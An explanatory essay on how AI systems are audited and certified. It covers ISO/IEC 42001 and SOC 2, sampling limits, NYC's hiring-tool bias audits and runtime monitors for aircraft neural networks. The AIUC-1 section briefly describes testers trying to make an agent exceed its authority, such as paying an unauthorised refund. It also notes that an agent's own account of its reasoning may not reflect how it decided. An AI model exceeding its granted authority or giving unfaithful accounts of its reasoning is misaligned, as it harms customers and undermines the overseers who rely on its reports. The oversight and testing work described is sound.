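When auditors find that the client has not met a requirement, they record a nonconformity. The client must correct any major nonconformity, and the certifier must verify the correction, before it can issue the certificate. For a minor one, the client needs only an acceptable plan for correcting it. If the certifier cannot verify the correction of a major nonconformity within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2. People who did not carry out the audit make the final certification decision.

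The certificate normally lasts three years. The certifier returns for a surveillance audit in each of the first two years, with the first visit no more than 12 months after the certification decision. These audits need not cover the whole management system, but they always cover the client's internal audits, complaints, earlier nonconformities and recent changes. ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the certifier to adapt the surveillance audits to the risks of the client's AI systems.

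In the third year, the certifier audits the whole management system and considers how it performed over the full cycle. Between scheduled audits, the certifier can visit at short notice or unannounced to investigate a complaint. It must suspend the certificate if the client persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements.

The bank must tell the certifier without delay about major changes to its management system. A new version of the scoring model would not necessarily count as a major change, so the bank could put three new versions into use between visits and keep its certificate if it approved each one under its procedure.

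### Independence and product certificates

ISO/IEC 42006 bars certifiers from advising their ISO/IEC 42001 clients on the management of AI, information security, data protection or risk, because an auditor who had designed the bank's review procedure would be judging their own work. Certifiers also cannot carry out a client's internal audits, even under another name. They may point out what could be improved but must not recommend a particular solution.

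The rules also require every auditor on the team to be able to apply knowledge of AI. The team as a whole must be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the responsible part of the management system. For example, if the bank had wrongly refused hundreds of older applicants, the auditors should be able to work back from the complaints to a cause such as a missing test by age group.

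A certificate for version 3.2 of the scoring model would come under ISO/IEC 17065, which governs certifiers of products, processes and services. ISO/IEC allow a product certifier to use an existing ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to avoid repeating work. The standards still keep the two certificates separate. According to NABCB's checklist, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services.

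In *AI Assessment in Practice*, Forster, Schilling and colleagues describe a scheme they developed with the certification company CertX for assessing an AI system directly. They drew on 38 standards, laws and guidance documents to write 139 objectives and 260 ways of meeting them. Some of these concern the developer's processes or documents, and others require technical methods, of which the team identified 95. For one objective, the applicant must choose and justify performance measures and state the results it expects on the training, validation and test data.

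An assessor using this scheme would learn much more about the model than an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor needs to know. But the version Forster and colleagues describe did not cover fairness or data privacy, which they planned to add. For a lender, fairness would be one of the main reasons to want a product certificate.

### What a SOC 2 report adds

Suppose the bank rents its scoring software from a vendor whose servers apply the review rule and send borderline cases to the bank's loan officers. The bank would probably ask the vendor for a SOC 2 report. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants created this type of report, in which a company describes its system and controls and an independent accountant gives an opinion on them.

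The accountant works from published criteria in five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is required, so a vendor can leave out processing integrity, which covers whether a system processes data completely and accurately. The vendor's report may then contain nothing about the review rule. *ISO 42001 Certification in the UK*, a question-and-answer guide, notes that SOC 2 does not address risks specific to AI, such as bias.

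A Type 1 report gives an opinion on whether the company had suitably designed controls on one date. The auditor might read the specification of the review rule and inspect the settings on 30 June to confirm that the rule was on, but that would not show whether it was on in May.

A Type 2 report also covers operating effectiveness, meaning whether the controls worked throughout a period, often six or twelve months. The auditor lists each control, the test and the result, so readers can see individual failures, called exceptions, even when the overall opinion is favourable. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* also describes stage 2 of the ISO/IEC 42001 audit as an evaluation of operational effectiveness, but the certificate does not come with a published list of tests and results.

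When people carry out a control, such as approving a software change, the auditor usually takes a sample from the whole period. Auditors often test an automated control once and then test the controls over software changes, reasoning that unchanged code will treat the same input the same way. This works well for the review rule, which only compares two numbers, but less well for an AI agent, which may respond differently to the same request.

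### Testing the list before taking the sample

The bank may want stronger evidence that the rule referred every borderline application in 2025. The vendor gives the auditor a list of 3,000 applications that scored within 20 points of the pass mark of 520. Before choosing any of them, the auditor has to establish that the list is complete and accurate, which might take four steps:

1. **Read the query that produced the list.** A query for scores from 501 to 539 would miss applications at exactly 500 and 540. A query for cases with the status "referred" would be much worse. It would return only cases in which the rule had worked, so the sample could never contain a failure.
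2. **Watch the vendor run the query.** The auditor notes the number of rows on the screen and compares it with the file received, in case someone removed rows after the export.
3. **Check accuracy from the list to the source.** The auditor picks some rows and compares the date, score and model version with the original records.
4. **Check completeness from another source to the list.** The auditor picks applications from a separate record, finds their scores and confirms that each borderline one is on the list.

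The best source for the last step is the bank's own record of the applications it sent, because an application that the vendor's system dropped on arrival might be missing from every table on the vendor's servers.

### What a clean sample can rule out

The auditor now picks 60 of the 3,000 applications at random and finds that all 60 went to a loan officer. If the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of finding no failures in a sample of *n* would be about (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the limit at 95% confidence, the auditor looks for the failure rate that would produce a clean sample only 5% of the time:

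*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 60 items, the answer is 4.9%. If the rule had failed in at least 4.9% of cases, a random sample of 60 would have caught at least one failure at least 95% of the time. For 90% confidence, 0.10 replaces 0.05.

| Sample with no exceptions | Limit at 90% confidence | Limit at 95% confidence | Failures among 3,000 at the 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 items | 8.8% | 11.3% | About 339 |
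| 60 items | 3.8% | 4.9% | About 146 |

Even if the auditor finds no exceptions in a sample of 60, well over 100 borderline applicants could therefore have missed the human review they were due. One exception among the 60 would raise the 95% limit to about 7.7%. To lower the limit to 1%, the auditor would need about 300 items without an exception.

Short failures are particularly easy to miss. Suppose someone switched the rule off for one week, during which 58 of the 3,000 applications arrived. A random sample of 60 applications would miss all 58 about 31% of the time, and a sample of 25 would do so about 61% of the time.

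Software could instead check all 3,000 entries for a referral. The auditor would still need a sample for questions that take human judgement, such as whether the notes show that the officer really considered the application.

### Whether only runtime evidence counts as proof

A 2026 article published by ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security specialists, argues that many organisations still treat AI governance as a documentation exercise. They set up review boards, publish principles and record how they chose a model. According to the article, these steps "express intent, not proof", and only runtime evidence can prove that a system behaved correctly when it mattered.

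The article's main example is an internal assistant that correctly answers a question about executives' pay, using data that the person asking had no right to see. An accuracy test would count this as a success. To find the failure, an auditor would need to know who made the request, which data the system retrieved and whether that person was allowed to use it, which controls were in force, and which versions of the model, settings and data were active.

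The article argues convincingly that a transcript of the question and answer would not be enough, and the argument applies equally to a bank whose log leaves out the results of the review rule. Some frameworks now specify log fields more closely. A draft requirement from HITRUST, which runs a security certification programme, includes the time of the input, the user's account, the origin of the request, the exact output and the model version. Those fields would identify who asked about executives' pay, but would not by themselves show whether that person had permission to see the data.

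"Proof" is too strong a word, though. A sample of 60 perfect records of the kind the article describes would let the auditor rule out only failure rates above about 4.9%, and only among the events on the list. Checking every record would remove that limit, but the auditor could still miss unlogged events and false entries.

The article also undervalues the policy. Suppose the log shows the review rule running every time with a margin of 10 points. The auditor can identify this as a failure only because a document sets the margin at 20. Stage 2 audits and Type 2 reports already compare written requirements with records of what happened, so the criticism applies better to organisations that only write policies than to those that go through these audits properly.

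### AIUC-1, a standard for agents

AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents, which are systems that take actions through tools such as email, code or payments. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American business, maintains it. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation governs its AI, while AIUC-1 covers a specific deployment of an agent, according to *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) by Schellman, a firm that audits against both standards.

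AIUC described the standard in its *Response to Consultation*, sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The standard's 15 July release has 51 active requirements, some optional, on data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. AIUC gives the example of an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. The company running the agent would show the auditor which tools the agent may use, its transaction limits and the records of its tool calls. An outside tester would then try to make the agent exceed its authority.

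AIUC-1 requires outside specialists to repeat its tests for tool calls, harmful answers, off-topic answers and invented facts at least every three months. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* puts the number of adversarial test scenarios at more than 5,000. Testing this often is an advantage over a yearly visit, especially for a product that changes every few weeks. The tests show how the agent responds when a tester tries to mislead it, but an auditor would still need the logs to find out what refunds it paid to real customers.

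The logging requirement is weaker. A company should log inputs, processing steps, outputs and related details, and store the logs with suitable retention periods and access controls. Under a separate requirement, it should also track tool calls. But the two measures that would help an outsider most are optional. The company "may" record the full chain of an agent's actions and approvals, and it "may" make the logs tamper-evident so that gaps and reordering can be detected.

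The evidence for logging can be thin too. The website myctrl.tools has a copy of what appears to be an earlier release. The typical evidence it lists is a screenshot of the logging code or settings, or some example log entries, supplied every 12 months. A screenshot shows that the company had configured logging when it was taken, which is closer to SOC 2 Type 1 evidence than to Type 2.

In its submission, AIUC recommended relying on records of an agent's execution instead of the agent's own account of its reasoning, which may not reflect how it reached a decision. These records include the data retrieved, each tool call and its result, the permissions used, the outcome of each policy check and any human approval. This is good advice, and it goes further than the logging that AIUC-1 requires.

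AIUC-1 also divides the work differently from ISO/IEC 42001. According to Schellman, AIUC's team first helps the client find and fix gaps, then runs the technical tests, and the audit follows. Accredited outside auditors, including Schellman and the British certifier BSI, assess the controls. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes BSI's part as the operational controls audit. AIUC then reviews the results and issues the certificate.

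An ISO/IEC 42001 certifier could not help a client fix its gaps and then certify it. AIUC discloses its commercial interest in third-party assurance, and the outside auditors provide some protection, but AIUC itself runs the recurring technical tests. A buyer should therefore ask for the test results as well as the certificate, and check which agent, tools and model version they cover.

### NIST's draft on documentation

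In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft, AI 300-1, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026). It contains templates for documenting data sets and models, and someone could check whether a published document conforms to them. Use is voluntary, and a company must meet the draft's requirements only if it claims to conform.

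Amironesei and Dunietz recommend writing documentation throughout development, keeping it current and stating when it was last updated. They expect public documents to contain less than those a company gives to regulators or business partners, partly because full detail could expose trade secrets or help attackers. An auditor would therefore need to ask for the internal version.

The draft defines a model as only its architecture and parameters, and excludes surrounding software such as output filters. It leaves the documentation of whole systems to future work because NIST considers practice in that area less mature. The bank could fill in the templates correctly for its scoring model without mentioning the review rule, which acts on the score after the model produces it.

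In comments on an earlier outline, the Center for Democracy and Technology had asked for clearer guidance on whole systems (CADE, *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*). NIST accepted comments on the July draft until 16 September 2026 and planned to revise it again, possibly for the last time. It will then submit the text to the American committee that takes part in ISO/IEC's work on AI, and the committee may propose it as an international standard.

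## New York City's hiring law: auditing a tool from records of its use

Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer may use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. The auditor works mainly from records of how the tool treated real applicants, whereas an assessor under the EU's AI Act starts from a technical file. The city passed the law in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), the city was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial decision software.

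The audit produces figures but has no pass mark. The auditor does not have to give an opinion on whether the tool is fair, and the city's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, 2023), says the law requires no specific action in response to the results. An employer whose tool has poor figures can keep using it under this law, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

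### Who must publish what

Suppose the bank has an office in New York, receives 1,000 applications for jobs there, and uses software to choose whom to interview. The law covers screening as well as final hiring decisions. The bank must make sure that an audit takes place, even if it rents the software. The vendor has no such duty, but it may commission an audit and share it with its customers.

The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the bank or the vendor or have a financial stake in either. The department does not approve auditors or keep a list of them.

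The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires the bank to post a summary of the latest audit on the employment section of its website before using the tool. The summary must include the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each category and the results. The bank must also post the date it began using the tool, and keep all this information online for at least six months after it last uses the tool.

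The bank must tell candidates who live in the city that it uses such a tool, and what the tool assesses, at least 10 business days in advance. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process, if one is available, but the rule does not require the bank to offer one. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

### Selection rates and impact ratios

For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, which is the number selected divided by the number who applied. The impact ratio compares that rate with the rate of the most selected group:

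impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

The bank's figures might look like this, with three groups for simplicity:

| Group | Applied | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 400 | 200 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Asian | 250 | 120 | 48% | 0.96 |
| Black | 200 | 84 | 42% | 0.84 |
| Unknown | 150 | Not required | Not required | Not required |

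Readers usually compare these ratios with 0.8. Under the "four-fifths rule", a guideline for enforcing federal employment law, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The bank's tool looks acceptable by this rule of thumb, although Local Law 144 does not adopt it.

The auditor makes the same calculation for men and women, and again for combinations of sex and race, such as Black women. Checking these combinations can reveal a problem that doesn't show up in the broader groups, but some combinations include very few people. In one of the city's worked examples, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for an impact ratio of 0.789. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must explain why and still publish the group's size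 and rate.

Some tools give each applicant a score instead of selecting anyone. For these, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of its members who scored above the median. A group's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group.

The median may have little to do with how the employer uses the scores. Suppose 52% of White applicants and 44% of Black applicants score above the median of 61. The bank would publish the ratio of these rates, 0.85. But if it interviews only people who score above 80, and 20% of White applicants and 10% of Black applicants do so, the ratio of interview rates is 0.50.

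### Applicants whose race or sex is unknown

The bank's table leaves out 150 people who did not state their race. The bank must publish how many people it excludes from the calculation, and the department does not allow auditors to use software to guess those people's race or sex.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, show how much difference such people could make. If *x* applicants are unknown, the method assumes that all of them belong to one group and that the tool rejected all of them or selected all of them. The group's true selection rate must then lie between these limits:

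selected ÷ (applied + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + *x*) ÷ (applied + *x*)

For the bank's Black applicants, the lower limit is 84 ÷ 350, or 24%, and the upper limit is 234 ÷ 350, or about 67%. Dividing both by the White rate of 50% gives an impact ratio between 0.48 and 1.34.

Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the extremes are unlikely, but far fewer people could change the bank's result. If 11 of the 150 were Black applicants whom the tool rejected, and the White rate stayed at 50%, the ratio would fall below 0.8.

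The bank could narrow the range without learning anyone's race, because it knows how many of the 150 the tool selected. If the tool selected 60, at most 90 could be rejected Black applicants, and the range shrinks to between 0.58 and 1.11. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors calculate results for applicants of unknown race or sex, but the law requires only a count of them.

### Historical data and test data

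An audit must normally use historical data, which the rule defines as data collected while an employer used the tool to assess candidates. For the bank, this would be the software's record of each applicant and the outcome, combined with the applicant's answers about race and sex.

Several employers that use the same tool may pool their data for one audit. An employer can rely on the pooled result if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. The rule sets no minimum contribution and does not require the employers to be hiring for similar jobs. If the bank supplied 1,000 of 50,000 applications, a low ratio among its applicants would barely affect the published figure.

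Test data means anything else, such as invented applications. An audit may use it only if there are too few historical data for a statistically significant result. The rule gives three examples:

- An employer about to use a tool for the first time may rely on other employers' historical data or on test data.
- An employment agency with only six months of its own data may add them to a pool, or rely on test data.
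- An employer with three years of sufficient data may use its own records or a pool to which it contributes, but may not use test data.

The department has set no standard for statistical significance and leaves that question to the auditor. It has also set no standard for the quality of test data, and asks only that the summary explain why the auditor used test data and where they came from. An employer can also limit the historical data to one region or period, although the department says the audit should explain why.

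This preference for real records is the law's main strength as a rule of evidence, but the law does not require the auditor to check that the records are complete. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules also leave the auditor to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### What the ratios leave out

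An auditor can calculate every required figure without knowing how the tool was trained. The figures also don't measure the tool's accuracy, meaning whether the people it selects would do the job better than those it rejects. A tool that picked applicants at random would be useless to the bank, but with enough applicants its impact ratios would all be close to 1.

An auditor cannot tell from a low impact ratio alone what caused it. The training data may have favoured one group, the tool may have given weight to something irrelevant to the job, or the groups may have differed in relevant experience. To distinguish between these explanations, an auditor would need the training documentation and evidence about the job, but Wright and colleagues note that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the vendor's training data.

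The required categories cover only sex, race and ethnicity. A tool could reject every applicant over 60, or mark down people whose disability affected their speech in a video interview, and still have perfect ratios. Gerchick and colleagues found that nearly every published audit covered only the required categories.

### What employers have published

Wright and colleagues tested how easily a job seeker could find the audits. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, 155 student investigators searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. The sample came mainly from employers that had hired Cornell University graduates, so it leaned towards professional jobs.

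| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without openings there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not have seen notices that employers sent only to applicants.

Nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports were below 0.8, the four-fifths line. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, if not most, fall below it. Some also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a reason to do this, because a low ratio on their own website could help a rejected applicant sue. The published audits may therefore be the more favourable ones, though Wright and colleagues say they cannot prove this from their data.

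Gerchick and colleagues collected a larger set, 116 audits in 44 reports, published between July 2023 and early November 2024. Of these audits, 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two results are compatible because one audit contains many ratios, and a single low one puts the audit in the 53%.

In 83% of the audits, the records lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and in several, applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. Using the limits described above, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that the true values of 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the share fell to 28%. The second figure is more realistic, but it is still high enough that a published ratio of 0.85 is weak evidence that a tool meets the four-fifths rule.

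About 75% of the reports used historical data, 16% used test data, and the source was unclear in the rest. In one case the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. An audit done this way can include the calculations the rule requires without providing any information about the tool.

Tools were also hard to follow over time. The researchers found 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023, and some employers had overwritten the old audit by posting the new one at the same web address. Without version numbers, a reader could not tell whether a changed ratio came from a new model or from different applicants.

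### Employers decide whether the law applies

The most damaging objection to the law concerns the employers that posted nothing. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. If the bank gives the software's score a weight of 40%, a written test 40% and an interview 20%, its tool falls outside the law. Another bank that gave identical software a weight of 50% could need an audit every year.

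Outsiders cannot see these weights. An employer without a posted audit might not use such a tool, might believe its tool falls outside the definition, or might be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance." A researcher can count the employers that comply but cannot tell how many of the others are required to. The team wrote to employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

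The law covers a tool if its score carries the most weight, even when a recruiter makes the final choice. A critic quoted in Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) overstated the exemption by saying that a company escapes the law if it can claim some human involvement. In practice, though, the employer judges whether the score carries the most weight, and nobody routinely checks that judgement.

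Runtime logs could help check the bank's claim that the score counted for only 40%. If they showed that recruiters had followed the software's recommendation in 990 of 1,000 cases, the bank would need to explain that claim. The summary that employers must publish contains no such comparison.

### The Comptroller's audit and the city's reply

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called that enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read procedures and placed test calls to 311, the city's complaints line. 75% of the test calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according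 to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a summary on the blog of DCI, a firm that carries out these bias audits.

The Comptroller's staff also repeated the department's check of 32 companies' published audits. The department had found one problem, while the staff found at least 17 potential ones, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the public posting. The department had not used its enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

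The gap between one and 17 is strong evidence that the department's reviews were superficial. It is a poor guide to employers in general, because the 32 companies came from lists of companies that had already published audits.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. In 2024 a spokesperson had said it had received no complaints. This reply is weak evidence of compliance, because rejected applicants seldom know that software assessed them and most of the test complaints never reached the department. But the critics have not shown widespread non-compliance either, since they lack the same information.

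The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to track complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and use interviews, demonstrations of tools and system documents in its investigations. It declined to look for violations beyond those raised in complaints or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. The Comptroller concluded that the department may investigate on its own initiative but rarely does, whereas Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving it no such power.

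The law's requirements appear not to have changed in 2026. In August, the department's web page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still described the same annual audit, publication and notices. But the department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, and the mayor has given it more money and staff. In a November alert, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to make an inventory of their automated employment decision tools.

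Gerchick and colleagues propose requiring employers to register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool. A register would give the city a permanent copy of each audit and make late renewals easy to spot. It would still omit employers that had decided the law did not apply to them, unless they too had to file a statement of which tools they use and how much weight they give each one.

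## Aircraft: documenting the learning process or certifying a runtime monitor

An auditor in New York can count a hiring tool's results after it has screened thousands of people, but aviation authorities must approve an aircraft's software before it carries passengers. They rely mainly on records of how engineers specified, wrote and tested the software. These records are poorly suited to trained neural networks, so the industry is working on two solutions. Learning assurance extends the records to cover the data and the training. Runtime assurance adds a simpler, fully verified program that takes over from the network when the aircraft gets close to danger.

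### How DO-178C works

Most developers of airborne software seek approval by following DO-178C, which the American standards organisation RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE published in 2011 to replace DO-178B. The US regulator, the FAA, certifies only complete aeroplanes, engines and propellers, as the computer scientist John Rushby explained in *Just-in-Time Certification* (2007). The FAA therefore judges software as part of a particular aircraft.

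The developer first assesses what would happen if the software failed. This assessment determines the software's level, which sets the number of objectives the developer must meet.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: the aircraft may be unable to keep flying and land safely | 71 |
| B | Hazardous: a large loss of safety margin, or serious injuries | 69 |
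| C | Major: a significant loss of safety margin, or a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 |
| D | Minor: a slight loss of safety margin | 26 |
| E | None | 0 |

Engineers write high-level requirements, refine them into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, and then write the code. They must be able to trace each part of the code to a requirement, and each requirement to the code and the tests. Code with no requirement behind it might do something nobody asked for. Reviewers check every stage, and at the higher assurance levels someone other than the author must do many of the checks. The developer keeps the plans, review records, test results and problem reports for the authority to inspect.

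Testing also gets stricter. At level A, tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself, a measure called MC/DC. Suppose the software sounds a warning if the aircraft is below 500 feet *and* its wheels are up. Three tests are enough: low with wheels up (warning), low with wheels down (silence), and high with wheels up (silence). A decision with *n* conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests, whereas testing every combination would take 2ⁿ.

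### Why a trained network fits badly

Engineers use machine learning for tasks that are hard to program conventionally, such as using a camera to find the runway and guide the autopilot towards it. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) gives seeing in poor visibility as an example of such a task.

The code that runs the network is short and repetitive. It multiplies and adds millions of numbers, called weights, that were set during training. A test with a single image might execute almost every line, so the developer could report high code coverage without learning whether the system can find a runway in rain. The developer can trace the multiplication routine to a requirement, but no requirement explains why a particular weight is 0.31 rather than 0.29.

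The industry committee writing a standard for machine learning in aircraft described the same gap to the FAA in SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). In conventional software, people write the low-level design for other people to read and audit. In a trained model, the machine produces that design, and nobody can trace it directly to the aircraft's requirements. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) describes this as a shift from requirements-driven to data-driven development.

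### Learning assurance

The European regulator, EASA, responds by asking for evidence about the data and the learning. Conventional development follows a V shape, from requirements down to code and back up through tests. *CoDANN II* (2021), a report by EASA and Daedalean, a company developing a visual landing system, extends this V into a W. The developer sets requirements for the network, prepares the data, trains the model and verifies the result. It then installs the model on the aircraft's hardware and verifies it again, because rounding the weights to fit a smaller chip can change the model's behavior. An independent check of the data and the learning follows.

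EASA's March 2024 concept paper on machine learning (Issue 02) turns these steps into objectives. The table applies the main ones to the camera system, with invented details.

| Subject | Records the applicant should produce | Camera system |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | The range of each parameter within which the network is designed to work | Daylight, visibility above 5 km, limits on image blur |
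| Data | Origin, relevance, accuracy, labelling rules, protection from corruption, completeness, and independence of the training and test sets | Which airports and seasons the images cover, and who marked the runway's corners |
| Training | A plan for the learning process, with strict version control of models | The settings and results of each training run |
| Generalisation | Evidence that the model performs well enough on data it has not seen | The error at airports missing from the training images |

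Independence between the data sets matters because successive frames from one landing look almost the same. If some went into the training set and others into the test set, the test would mostly measure how well the network had memorized its training data.

Completeness is harder to show. If the developer describes the operating conditions with six parameters and divides each into ten bands, there are a million combinations. Some cannot occur, and the acceptable range of one parameter may depend on the value of another. The developer has to argue that its images cover the combinations that matter, and an assessor can challenge that argument without understanding the model's weights.

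The network's operating conditions may be narrower than the aircraft's. For example, the aircraft could be approved to fly in snow while the camera system is not, so the system needs a way to detect snow. EASA therefore wants requirements for monitoring the operating conditions, detecting inputs unlike the training data, and recording data in flight. The recordings are for the continuing safety assessment, the applicant's monitoring of performance, and accident investigations. Learning assurance already includes some runtime checks, although the applicant has to specify them before approval.

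### The rules are still in draft

Manufacturers could propose neural networks before new regulations were in place. After receiving such a proposal in a certification project, EASA issued a special condition, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022). Special conditions add requirements where existing rules do not cover a new technology. This one supplements the rules for small aeroplanes and requires applicants to show that they meet each applicable objective in the first concept paper. This made the paper's otherwise voluntary guidance mandatory for projects under the special condition.

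EASA is developing general rules in two steps. In November 2025, it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal on AI assurance, human factors and ethics. The proposal covers AI that assists people or works with them under their oversight. EASA says it responds to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, so that aviation can apply them through its own regulations. Comments closed in March 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA had still not responded to them in September. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular parts of aviation.

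In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and "advanced automation", in which the person responsible may be remote or absent.

The industry standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is late. The first American ballot drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked cases are due in June 2027.

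The standard's first edition will cover only supervised learning, in which people supply examples with the right answers, and only models that stop learning before they enter service. SAE International and EUROCAE also exclude any use above level C. If a mistake by the camera system could cause a crash and nothing else on the aircraft would prevent it, the manufacturer could not rely on this standard.

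### How runtime assurance works

One way round that limit is to make sure that something else on the aircraft would prevent the crash. ASTM F3269, first published in 2017 for drones and later extended to other aircraft, describes an architecture for doing so. It has five main parts:

- The complex function does the job, and may be a neural network that nobody can fully verify.
- An input manager checks the sensor data and passes it on.
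- A safety monitor compares the aircraft's state with limits set in advance.
- One or more recovery functions can bring the aircraft back to safety by simple means.
- A switch gives control to a recovery function when the monitor finds that a limit is near.

In normal flight, the camera system guides the autopilot down an imaginary corridor to the runway. The monitor uses satellite positioning to check that the aircraft stays inside the corridor. If the aircraft gets too close to the edge, the switch disconnects the camera system and a conventional program makes the aircraft climb away. The monitor only has to recognise an unsafe position, so it does not need to find the runway as precisely as the network does.

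It must act early enough for the recovery to work:

distance from the edge ≥ sideways speed × reaction time + distance needed to recover

If the aircraft is drifting at 3 metres per second, the monitor and switch take one second, and stopping the drift takes another 12 metres, the monitor has to act at least 15 metres from the edge. A larger margin is safer but causes more needless climbs, which burn fuel and give the crew extra work.

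The developer then applies the strictest verification to the monitor, the switch and the recovery function. These are small conventional programs whose requirements engineers can trace under DO-178C. The network can have a lower assurance level if the safety assessment shows that the other parts would contain its failures.

The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system is a well-tested example of the same idea, with the pilot in place of the complex function. The US Air Force began using it in 2014. A computer compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. When a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at about 5 g and returns control to the pilot. The system has saved at least ten pilots, including a student who lost consciousness in a hard turn in 2016.

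These rescues are strong evidence that a simple monitor can prevent accidents without determining why the pilot has stopped flying properly. They are weaker evidence for a monitor on a camera-based landing system. A fighter pilot diving at a hillside almost never intends to hit it, and pulling up is nearly always right. A landing aircraft is supposed to touch down, so its monitor has to distinguish a good landing from a bad one, and an unnecessary climb just above the runway is also risky.

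### Approving the monitor and reading its log

Certifying a runtime monitor still depends on evidence collected before use. The authority examines the monitor's requirements, code and tests, and could approve it before it had logged anything. The monitor's log instead supports claims about what happened in service.

Suppose a fleet makes 20,000 approaches and the log records 14 takeovers by the monitor. Engineers find that the camera system was wrong in three cases and that the monitor was too cautious in the other 11. They can use the three to improve the training data and the 11 to adjust the monitor's margin, but they cannot conclude that the other 19,986 approaches were safe. If the satellite receiver was off by 40 metres on one of them, the monitor might have recorded a normal approach while the aircraft was outside the corridor. The airport's radar record could reveal the error.

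### Rushby's case for moving some checks to runtime

In his 2007 paper, Rushby went further and argued that part of certification itself could take place on board. He limited the idea to automated checks, since a computer can repeat a calculation in flight but not an expert's judgement. One of his examples is the configuration of an aircraft's shared computers, which can run to 50,000 lines. Testing every possible combination of settings is very difficult, but each aircraft uses only one at a time, so a program could check that one against the requirements as the computer loads it.

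A runtime check can be more credible than the same check at the design stage. Designers have to anticipate every state the system could reach, whereas a program on board starts from the current state and may need to check only a short way ahead.

The following year, Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, set the idea within an assurance case, also called a safety case. This is a structured argument that states a claim about safety, the evidence for it, and the reasoning that connects them. He writes the argument as a theorem:

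A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

If the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ are true, the system S meets the requirement R. For the camera system, R might be "the aircraft stays in the corridor", and the assumptions might include a clean lens and visibility above 5 km. Writing the assumptions down lets engineers question them before approval and build monitors for some of them. A broken assumption is not always dangerous, so the response can range from a log entry to an immediate recovery.

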